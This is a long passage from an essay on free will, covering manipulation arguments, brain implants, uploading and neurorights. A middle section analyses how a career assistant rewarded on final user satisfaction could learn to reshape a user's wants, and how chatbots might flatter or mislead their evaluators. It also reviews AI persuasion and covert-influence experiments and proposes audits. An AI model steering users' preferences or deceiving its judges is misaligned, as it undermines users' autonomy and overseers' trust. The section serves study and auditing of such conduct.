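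Critics doubted that Centaur works as a model of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task descriptions, leaving little more than the record of earlier choices, and found that Centaur still beat the specialised models on some tasks. It may have been predicting from patterns in those choices, as Aaronson's program did with G and H, but in a more sophisticated way. A predictor doesn't have to think like a person to be right, but one that relies on patterns in repeated choices will have little evidence to use when someone makes a choice for the first time.

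Both projects used language models that are now well out of date, so newer models could probably predict at least as accurately. Neither project predicted the kind of decision that would most affect Ruth's view of herself. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts which dinners, films and socks people will choose but regularly misses their life-altering decisions, and he suspects it would shake most people's sense of freedom only slightly. A more demanding test would use sealed predictions about whether thousands of people like Ruth will change careers in the next year. The machine would have to predict more accurately than their sisters, who have known them much longer.

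## Are people free if a machine has shaped what they want?

A machine that determines what a person wants is more worrying than one that only predicts their choices, since prediction alone doesn't change those choices. Compatibilism is also less reassuring about such a machine. Compatibilists such as Frankfurt hold that people act freely when they endorse the desire they act on, but the machine may have produced both the desire and the endorsement.

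In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr (2019) gives the example of Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor fails to persuade her to spend all her time studying, so he has neuroscientists secretly change her values. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons and decides to study. Nobody forces her, and she endorses her desire to study, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Still, it seems that the professor made the decision.

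Conditioning raises the same worry without any neuroscience. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the founder of a utopian community calls it "the freest place on earth" because its members can do whatever they want. He has had them conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. The philosopher Robert Kane objects that the members' purposes are not their own, since their conditioners created those purposes.

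### Professor Plum and the goddess Diana

Philosophers have turned cases like these into an argument against compatibilism. The best-known version is Derk Pereboom's, which Michael McKenna sets out in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*. It describes four versions of a Professor Plum, each of whom kills a Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him with a radio-like device. They produce his mental states moment by moment, including the reasoning that leads to the killing.
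2. Neuroscientists created Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, and in his circumstances this leads to the killing.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being. His family and community trained him to be exactly as selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and he turned out exactly as selfish.

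Every Plum meets the conditions for freedom that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, is not driven by an irresistible desire, endorses the desire he acts on, responds sanely to reasons, and can govern himself by moral reasons. Yet most people would say the radio-controlled Plum is not responsible for the killing. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. A delay between the scientists' work and the killing doesn't make Plum responsible, and neither does replacing the scientists with parents or the parents with ordinary causes. Pereboom concludes that if the radio-controlled Plum isn't responsible, nobody in a deterministic world is.

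Alfred Mele's *zygote argument* uses only two cases. The goddess Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will cause it by his own action. Bernie is like Ernie, except that his zygote formed in the usual way. If Ernie isn't free, and the origin of a zygote makes no difference to freedom, then Bernie isn't free either. Diana knows as much as the perfect predictor who listed Ruth's choices, but she also chooses the starting conditions. A superintelligence with her knowledge could determine before people were born what they would want, and never interfere with them afterwards.

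Manipulation would still be a problem for freedom if determinism were false. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe a gentle woman called Paru who dislikes her twin neighbours. Manipulators give her a murderer's values overnight. Until the last moment, nothing determines whether she will choose to kill one twin, choose to kill the other or fall unconscious. She kills one of them. Paru could have done otherwise, but many people would excuse her as readily as if her choice had been determined.

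### McKenna's hard line

A compatibilist can answer by denying that the manipulated person is unfree, which philosophers call a *hard-line reply*. The alternative, a *soft-line reply*, is to find a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. McKenna takes the hard line and starts with the Plum who had a normal upbringing. This Plum can feel remorse, pride and gratitude like anyone else. The two sides disagree about whether he is responsible, so a fair-minded inquirer should begin undecided. If, as Pereboom insists, no step between the cases makes a difference, the inquirer should remain undecided about every Plum, including the radio-controlled one.

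McKenna claims only that it is not clear the radio-controlled Plum is unfree, not that he is free. That is enough to weaken Pereboom's argument, but it would give Beth little assurance that she is free.

McKenna prefers this reply because he thinks soft-line replies usually delay the problem. If a compatibilist says that Plum lacks some feature of a free person, Pereboom can add the feature to the story and ask again. A superintelligence might be able to add it to real people. If freedom required calm reflection or wholehearted endorsement, a machine that understood people well enough could design people who had both.

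Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he wrote that how freely a person acts does not depend on "the origin of the conditions" that lead to the choice. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer similarly thinks that even if Ernie's parents had conceived him so that he would perform a certain act thirty years later, their intentions would be irrelevant to his responsibility as an adult. Hard-liners also point to new parents and religious converts, whose values may change radically in ways they did not foresee or control.

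These replies are convincing about responsibility. If Ruth stole from the hospital, it would be odd to excuse her because a machine had made her love payroll work. But Fischer has also suggested that people's reactions to manipulation cases are really about autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. Ruth could be responsible for everything she does in the payroll office even though someone else chose her values.

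### Looking for a relevant difference

Some philosophers think the difference lies in the manipulator. Gideon Yaffe imagines a manipulator who confines someone in a dark room from an early age to make him too docile to help overthrow a monarch. A second person grows up in the same conditions through bad luck. If the second person started to become rebellious, nothing would stop him, whereas the manipulator would notice the same change in his prisoner and correct it. Yaffe says the manipulator *tracks* the result, so fewer lives are open to his prisoner.

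*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) raises several problems for this approach. Suppose that an electromagnetic storm gives a kind woman called Natalie the values of a murderer while she sleeps, and she kills her neighbour the next day. Many people would excuse her, although no manipulator was involved. Similarly, if Diana died as soon as she had made the zygote, Ernie would seem no freer.

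*Bypassing views* concern how the new values arrived. In another of Mele's examples, Chuck trained himself to be a wholehearted killer, while psychologists implanted the same values in the sweet-natured Sally overnight. Neither Sally nor Natalie had a chance to assess her new values before they became hers, so these views explain why both women seem less responsible than Chuck. But they can't explain why Ernie might be unfree, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities to bypass.

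They also need to allow for minor influences. Mele describes Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks. About once a day, a manipulator gives him an urge to snack that he can resist, and he gives in 5 per cent of the time. Carl seems no less responsible for giving in than he would be if the urges had arisen naturally.

Fischer agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on a person's history. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), he argues for a positive condition, that something must have happened in the person's past, rather than a negative one that only rules out events such as bypassing. In earlier work with Mark Ravizza, the positive condition was roughly that the person had come to see themselves as a fair target of praise and blame. Ernie could meet it by growing up normally. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency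 (Not Just Free Agency)* that behaviour produced by direct manipulation is not the person's intentional action. This view explains the case of the radio-controlled Plum but would not cover a machine that worked through conversation.

These views give different verdicts on a superintelligence that designs people's preferences:

| View | What matters | If it reshapes Ruth as an adult | If it designs her before birth |
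|---|---|---|---|
| Hard line | How she thinks and what she endorses now | She can be free | She can be free |
| Manipulator-focused | Whether another agent directed the result | She is less free | She is less free |
| Bypassing | Whether her values got round her ability to assess them | She is less free if they did | She can be free |

Ruth's assistant is a difficult case for bypassing views because it partly bypassed her judgement. She could read its three years of praise for payroll work and disagree with it, but she couldn't assess the nursing courses it had moved down the page. Yaffe's idea of tracking describes a further danger. Someone changed once by a storm may later change back, but a machine that kept watching Ruth could reverse her every change of mind.

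### How it can happen without malice

The assistant could steer Ruth into payroll even if the company behind it doesn't want her there. Suppose the company scores the assistant from 0 to 1 on how satisfied users are at the end of the process. Ruth wants to be a nurse, but training places are scarce and the work is hard, so the assistant can score at most 0.6 by helping her become one. Payroll jobs are plentiful. If she came to love payroll, her satisfaction would be 0.9, although by her present standards she would rate that life only 0.2.

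| What the assistant does | Judged by Ruth's original wants | Judged by her final wants |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her become a nurse | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Changes her wants and keeps her in payroll | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An assistant scored on Ruth's final satisfaction does better by changing what she wants. It doesn't need a plan to manipulate her. During training it tries many behaviours, and training strengthens those that score well. Praising payroll would be one of them.

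Persuasion might fail, leaving Ruth in payroll and still longing to be a nurse, with a satisfaction of 0.2. If it succeeds with probability p, the expected score is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds the 0.6 for helping her become a nurse when p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Making the assistant more persuasive, without changing its goal, could therefore lead it to change what she wants instead of helping her get it.

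Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a mathematical model of this problem. In the usual model of an AI system making decisions, a fixed reward function R scores each action. They add a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and different values of θ can give the same action different scores. Scoring everything by the person's final state, θ_H, means maximising

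Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1))

where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the system's action. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier views count for nothing. They see a resemblance to the standard way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them. A model can then score well by flattering the judges or hiding information from them.

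The assistant could instead serve the person's original wants, which in Ruth's case would correctly favour nursing, but it would then have no reason to respect a later change of mind. If she worked on a ward and found she hated it, the assistant would keep pushing her towards nursing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him in that life.

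Another option is to score each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Suppose nursing would give Ruth 0.6 every year, while changing her wants would mean one year at 0.2 followed by years at 0.9. Nursing scores higher over two years (1.2 to 1.1), but changing her wants scores higher over three (2.0 to 1.8), so a system that plans three years ahead has an incentive to change them. Planning only for the short term would remove this incentive but could create others. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention immediately and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system would have a reason to use it.

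Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Yaffe's account of manipulation could apply to systems like these even if nobody meant any harm, because tracking doesn't require an intention. If Ruth became interested in nursing again, an assistant pursuing final satisfaction would have a reason to talk her out of it.

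### How well can AI change people's minds?

The incentive matters only if AI can change what people want. Researchers have mostly tested whether a conversation with AI can change people's opinions on public issues, which is a narrower question.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than against a human opponent without them. In pairs where one debater was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time.

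The study doesn't show that AI persuades by tailoring arguments to the individual, although it became well known as evidence for that claim. The *Author Correction* (2026) reported a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, GPT-4 with personal facts was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (P = 0.07).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, with 19 models, 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. About 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

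Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a scoring model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. A chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and used the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a far larger commercial model. Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. The scoring rewarded persuasion whether or not the claims were true.

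AI is now better than experts at persuading people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. It also beat professional canvassers, both at changing opinions and at raising money for charity. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. That advantage seems to come from how many claims AI can make.

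Among 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. On average, someone who would otherwise have rated a policy at 40 out of 100 would have rated it at about 53 after the conversation and 42 at the follow-up. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

In all these experiments, people agreed to discuss a topic with an AI system that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert influence in everyday use, which is closer to what Ruth's assistant did, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

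The hidden campaign shifted participants' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group had a single open conversation on the same subject at the end, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden campaign would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

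Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 per cent of the group never saw it mention basic income. But people who had more conversations that mentioned basic income were no more persuaded, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

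These effects are much weaker than control. Even in the experiments against expert persuaders, about half of the people initially opposed to the AI's position still did not support it afterwards. A controller in Yaffe's sense could count on getting the result it wanted and would correct any relapse, whereas these systems shifted the average opinion and most of that change later disappeared. The changes were also in opinions about policies, which most people care about less than their work or family.

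An assistant like Ruth's still raises concerns. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had few natural openings to discuss basic income, but Ruth asks her assistant about jobs all the time. It can also influence her without arguing, because it decides which jobs and courses she sees. None of these experiments tested years of such influence or used a superintelligence. Makers also can't count on current models to refuse to persuade people. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to carry out the assigned persuasion in every conversation.

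### Telling persuasion from manipulation

A ban on all influence would rule out teaching and honest advice, so researchers have looked for ways to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. One approach is to compare an AI's influence with that of a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens give their views on an issue, study balanced information and discuss it, then give their views again. In the study, other people discussed the same policy proposals with one of six AI models, to test whether their attitudes changed in the same direction as the citizens' had.

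Ruth could try something like a deliberative poll for her own career by turning the assistant off for a month and talking to nurses and payroll clerks. If she still preferred payroll, that would be some evidence that the assistant had not misled her. But this approach considers only the conclusions people reach. An assistant could lie to Ruth and happen to lead her to the one she would have reached anyway.

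Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *unambiguous desirability*. A system passes if every possible version of the person, including any it could create, would consider its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Making Ruth love payroll would fail if the original Ruth would rather be left alone. Helping her become a nurse would also fail, because a Ruth who loved payroll would rather have stayed in payroll. Only an assistant that did nothing would be certain to pass, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their standard may be too restrictive.

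Honesty is a more practical requirement, but users can't enforce it on their own. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. Outsiders with access to the conversations would have to check the claims. Even then, an assistant could mislead Ruth using only true statements about payroll.

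Auditors could also test for tracking. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for changes in its answers to the same questions. Auditors could create simulated users who resemble Ruth, have some of them develop an interest in nursing, and compare the assistant's responses. Resistance alone would not prove manipulation, because a good careers adviser might raise objections too. But once a simulated Ruth had visited a ward, worked out the cost of training and answered every objection, a good adviser would help her apply. If the assistant instead looked for another way to change her mind, that would be stronger evidence of manipulation.

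## Would altering or uploading the mind free a person?

Ruth's assistant threatens her autonomy because someone else's system directs how her wants change. Transhumanists hope people will direct such changes themselves. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) includes control over one's own moods among the movement's aims, and argues that greater self-control tends to open more paths through life than it blocks.

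Suppose Ruth has an implant with a dial for each of her motives. She turns down the dread of decisions that made her rely on the assistant, and starts reading contracts for herself. She had wanted to lose the dread for years, and without it she can consider more of her options, so she has gained self-government. Suppose she instead turns down her longing to be a nurse, because it makes her days in payroll drag. She will be more content, but the longing also kept making her ask whether she was in the right job. Without it she may never have a reason to turn the dial back. She chose both changes, but the second removed part of what she could have used to judge it.

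Small steps don't entirely solve this problem. If Ruth adjusted herself every year and each time kept 95 per cent of what she cared about, only about 21 per cent would remain after thirty years. She might approve of each change even though her original self would be appalled by the final result. Ordinary ageing can have the same effect, though more slowly and with less choice. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, suggest judging whether a change is authentic by a person's values over time, which would at least take Ruth's earlier values into account.

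The dial wouldn't answer Galen Strawson's argument against ultimate responsibility either, because Ruth would have to choose her new motives with her old ones.

### Being designed by someone else

Other people might choose a person's traits before she can choose anything. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents selecting genes to enhance their children. He mentions brain chips and intelligent robots only as more extreme examples of the same trend. His argument depends on distinguishing what has grown from what someone has made. He thinks people can see themselves as authors of their own lives partly because each life begins with something no other person controlled. A teenager who learns that her parents designed her has to see part of herself as the result of their intentions.

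Defenders of enhancement point out that parents already shape their children with tutors and training camps. Habermas replies that upbringing works through reasons, so a child can answer back. A daughter whose parents pushed her into music can tell them they were wrong and later work out how the pressure affected her. She can't argue with a gene, which Habermas calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because a doctor can reasonably assume that the future person would agree to it.

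Habermas's objection is about how knowing she had been designed would affect a person's view of herself, though he admits that people might get used to it and say "so what?" The objection doesn't assume that genes fix anyone's behaviour.

Bostrom thinks they probably would. People in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. He adds that a designed person has as much choice as someone whose genes came from chance, and more if the design gave her better health or a wider range of talents. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* asks whether people whose parents had refused them protection from cancer would not also feel wronged. According to *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, a Times Higher Education review of Habermas's book, Habermas accepts that his argument would fail if an alteration increased a person's choices.

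These replies work for general abilities. If Ruth's parents had given her an excellent memory for numbers, she could have used it in payroll or to calculate drug doses on a ward. The replies are weaker if the parents also design what she wants. Bostrom argues that later generations would have the technology to undo whatever their ancestors had chosen for them, so they could answer Habermas's mute fact by reversing it. But if Ruth's parents had designed her to love payroll, she would not want to undo that choice even though she could.

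Habermas also puts too much weight on the child finding out what her parents did. If Ruth's parents never told her, she would be spared the distress, but she would be even less able to respond.

### What brain stimulation does to the sense of self

Doctors can already change moods and motives directly, though nobody can yet make a person love a particular job. In *deep brain stimulation*, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease and, more rarely, severe psychiatric illness.

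de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which fills people's days with unwanted thoughts and rituals such as hand washing. Thirteen felt that the treatment had made them more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. A patient called Lea said the compulsions used to rule her life and that she was now "a bit in charge again". She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict after a successful cure. Another woman found that her sex drive had risen so much that it seemed to belong to someone standing next to her. Her therapist changed the settings, and she felt like herself again.

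Other cases are harder to judge. With electrodes in his brain, a man called Adrian lost about 95 per cent of his compulsions, became talkative and spontaneous, and began listening to Johnny Cash instead of the Rolling Stones. He believes he is now the person he would have been if he had not fallen ill at 13. His wife is glad that he suffers less, but says he is not the man she married. On other stimulation settings, his compulsions came straight back. Neither can check who is right, because Adrian has had either the illness or the electrodes for his whole adult life.

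The stimulation may also affect the judgement patients use to assess it. De Haan and colleagues cite research on 40 people with Parkinson's disease whose relatives noticed that they had become more impulsive after surgery, though the patients themselves reported no such change. A drunk person is similarly unlikely to see their state as a problem. Patients' reports of feeling more like themselves are therefore good evidence of how they feel, but weaker evidence that they govern themselves better.

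Patients may not know when the device is affecting them. Science News' *What's it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?* describes a man called Jon, who knew that researchers would switch off his stimulation at some point in the study. One night a change in himself alarmed him so much that he emailed his psychiatrist to ask whether the researchers had already done it. They hadn't, but Jon couldn't tell whether his state was his own or the result of someone else's decision.

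Still, people can feel more in control of their lives while wanting less control of the device. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. As the researchers expected, patients came to feel more in control of their lives, but they wanted less control of the stimulator, when the researchers had expected them to want more. Among patients whose interviews were analysed, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control over its settings rose from 54 to 77 per cent. Many trusted the clinical team and were afraid of harming themselves. This is a sensible way to delegate, but these patients could still turn the device off, and the people who adjusted it regularly asked them how they felt.

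There isn't much evidence of this kind. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covered 77 works, of which 65 were commentaries or literature reviews, ten were interview studies and only two contained original quantitative data. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* concludes that changes in personality are not the norm and are usually mild. The patients also had illnesses that had taken over their lives, so we can infer little from their relief about what would happen if healthy people adjusted their characters for convenience.

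### When someone else controls the implant

A *brain-computer interface* reads activity in the brain and turns it into signals for a machine. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an early one that warned them of coming seizures. Four said it gave them more confidence or control, and one ignored it. The sixth had never thought of herself as epileptic. Her implant was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed. The device only predicted seizures, but it changed how free most of them felt.

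Rita Leggett, who took part in the same trial, came to feel that she and the device were one. Then NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a New Yorker article, reports that her neurologist told her in 2013 that the implant would have to come out. "I would've done anything to keep it," she told researchers, according to the Star-Telegram. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) describes a patient from this research who could act in new ways with the implant and suffered lasting trauma after it was removed. Nobody wanted to hurt Leggett, but her new freedom depended on a company's finances.

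Leggett had joined a temporary trial, but Zhao and Lin (2026) argue in *Consent in flux* that agreeing to removal in advance should not settle the matter, because people can't know what losing an implant would be like before they have lived with it. Zhao and Lin want doctors to ask for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study as a separate decision from giving up the device. That would help only if someone also had to pay for the upkeep, since the battery in Leggett's implant lasted just three years.

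More people will soon face this kind of dependence. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use, a system that helps paralysed people control robotic limbs. In November the US regulator allowed Neuralink to begin the late-stage trial that normally comes before an application for approval. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with more than 30 participants by then and that its implant was still experimental. Both systems turn brain activity into commands for machines, giving people back some control over the world without redesigning their characters.

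Self-adjusting stimulators, which monitor the brain and intervene automatically, come closer to Ruth's dial. *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a 2026 review, warns that continuously regulating mood could change a patient's sense of self. If an implant suppressed Ruth's discontent each time it arose, she might never learn that she had a reason to change jobs.

Companies also hope to sell implants to healthy people. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) call for a pause on such sales until researchers can test how the implants affect the mind. They point out that signals sent directly to the brain bypass the senses, so people have less control over what reaches them. They also ask whether a manufacturer could still own a device that has become part of someone's body, and mention fears of monthly subscriptions and "app stores" for the brain.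 The traditional legal answer, which emerged from the abolition of slavery, is that nobody can own another person's body or its parts. But owning the implant would give Ruth little protection if its maker could still change the software overnight.

### Would an upload be the same person?

Uploading would replace the brain altogether. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three forms. Technicians could freeze a brain, slice it, record its structure and simulate it on a computer, destroying the original. Tiny devices could replace the neurons one at a time. Or a scanner could record everything and leave the brain intact. None of these is possible yet. A person considering one would want to know whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be them.

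Chalmers argues that consciousness would survive if artificial parts gradually replaced a person's neurons. Each part does exactly what the old neuron did, so the person behaves normally throughout and keeps reporting experiences. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, at some stage the person would, for example, see in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible. His argument assumes that machines can duplicate what neurons do, which would be false if Aaronson is right that some minds can't be copied. Someone convinced that only living tissue can be conscious could also reject the argument by accepting that people would be badly wrong about their own experience.

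Even a conscious upload might be a different person. Suppose that technicians replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month. It is hard to believe that any one of these replacements kills him, so:

Dave₀ = Dave₁, Dave₁ = Dave₂, … , Dave₉₉ = Dave₁₀₀

It follows that Dave₁₀₀, who is fully artificial, is the same person as Dave₀, the original. If he can survive the change over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, and it isn't obvious why doing it all at once would be different.

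The *copying objection* leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the scanner leaves Dave's brain intact, so BioDave walks out of the clinic and DigiDave wakes up in the computer. It seems natural that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. BioDave and DigiDave can't both be identical to Dave, because then they would be identical to each other, but one may be eating lunch while the other isn't. And if DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

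Chalmers has no settled view. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate before having his brain destroyed. The philosopher Susan Schneider is more doubtful. In *Artificial You* (2019), she questions the popular idea that a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can move between computers. She points out that a person seems to be a single thing that follows a continuous path through space and time, while a pattern can exist in many places at once. She is also wary of gradual brain replacement, since it may only swap the person for a copy more slowly.

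Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity is the chain of memories, intentions and character traits that links someone now to someone later. It can hold between one person and two successors, so Dave could have everything that matters about survival in both BioDave and DigiDave, even though they can't both be him. Walker argues similarly in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading loses the particular person, or *token*, but saves the *type*, much as a novel survives when someone burns one copy of it.

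Parfit's view is more comforting about Ruth's projects than about Ruth herself. If she were dying and had a scan that left her brain intact, a digital Ruth could carry on with her plans, perhaps even her nursing course. The Ruth in the hospital bed would still be dying, and from her point of view the scan would have freed someone else.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent leaned towards thinking that a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, and 31 per cent thought the person would die. In a 2020 version that included a question about uploading, 27 per cent leaned towards survival and 54 per cent towards death. Chalmers expects that most people would come to accept gradual uploading once their friends had been through it and seemed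 the same as ever. But a perfect copy would sincerely say it had survived even if the original person had died, so we couldn't use such reports to determine whether the person had survived.

### Living on someone else's computer

Suppose uploading works, and Ruth wakes up in a computer as the same person. She no longer ages or gets ill. But if a company owns the computer, that company has more power over her than any employer or government has ever had over a human being.

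The company could pause her. She wouldn't feel anything, but in what seemed like the next moment her sister might be ten years older. It could also edit her to make her love payroll, without the years of persuasion her assistant needed.

Copying gives the company a less obvious form of control. Suppose it wants Ruth to sign a bad contract, and she would almost certainly refuse. It makes 500 copies of her, puts the case to each in a different way, and keeps one that signs. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one does is

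1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or more than 99 per cent. Nobody has edited the Ruth who signs or bypassed her judgement. She thought about the contract and accepted it for reasons of her own, so on Frankfurt's account she acted freely. Yet the company was almost certain to get its signature. It may also have killed 499 people who had said no or whose agreement it no longer needed.

Competition could further limit the freedom of uploaded people. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which employers copy the most productive uploads many times over, and wages fall close to the cost of running them. Many copies exist only to do a single task. These uploads would not suffer disease or old age, but they would still have to work to exist.

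Pettit's idea of non-domination explains why a kind owner would not be enough. Ruth would be safer if she owned her own hardware, or had a legal right to move to a host that the first company didn't control. For either, the law would first have to recognise her as a person. Encryption might prevent the owner of the computer running her from reading her thoughts, but the owner could still turn her off.

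### Is there a right to free will?

Some lawyers and scientists think minds need new legal protection long before anyone can upload one. The oldest proposal is *cognitive liberty*, a right to control one's own mental processes, which includes the right to alter them with technology and the right to refuse to. It is similar to morphological freedom but concerns the mind specifically. A campaign led by the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste calls for five "neurorights": mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement and protection from bias. The campaign defines the right to free will as people having ultimate control over their own decisions, without neurotechnology manipulating them without their knowledge.

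The part about hidden manipulation is reasonably clear, but "ultimate control" is not. Strawson thinks nobody has ultimate control, while compatibilists think freedom doesn't require it. A judge would have to take a side in that dispute or ignore the phrase. It is also unclear what would violate the right. Adrian's electrodes changed how he makes decisions, and he is delighted with them. Ruth's assistant steered her for three years using only words and rankings, so a right that covered only neurotechnology wouldn't help her.

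Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar, argued in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that governments should develop existing human rights instead of adopting any of the five neurorights. The moratorium proposal he later wrote with colleagues takes this approach, relying on the rights to privacy, health and mental integrity, and in severe cases on freedom of thought. An advantage of these rights is that they already bind many states, although courts have yet to work out exactly what mental integrity covers.

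The laws passed so far have mostly avoided free will. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data collected from a former senator through a headset. The court didn't need a theory of free will to decide the case. In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which Zhao and Lin describe as the first of its kind. It sets out principles to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty but doesn't bind governments.

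A narrower right might be easier to enforce. It could forbid anyone to alter a person's brain, or an upload, without informed consent, and entitle the person to see what had changed and have it reversed where possible. A court could apply this rule without deciding whether anybody has free will. For an upload, the court would need more evidence of consent than a signature. It would also have to find out how many copies had refused, since someone could keep asking copies until one agreed.

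## Can people be free under a benevolent superintelligence?

An uploaded person with a kind owner would still not be free, because the owner could pause or edit her. A superintelligence that governed society might have similar power over everyone, including people who had kept their original bodies. Suppose it means well and governs well. Nobody goes hungry, hospitals cure diseases they could once only treat, and a woman named Ruth finally trains as a nurse. Political philosophers disagree about whether Ruth would be free.

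### The kindly master

The Romans thought of a free person as someone without a master. In an interview with Persuasion, Philip Pettit describes their example of a slave whose gentle master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with this slave, so he has plenty of negative freedom. Pettit thinks he is still unfree, because everything he does depends on his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

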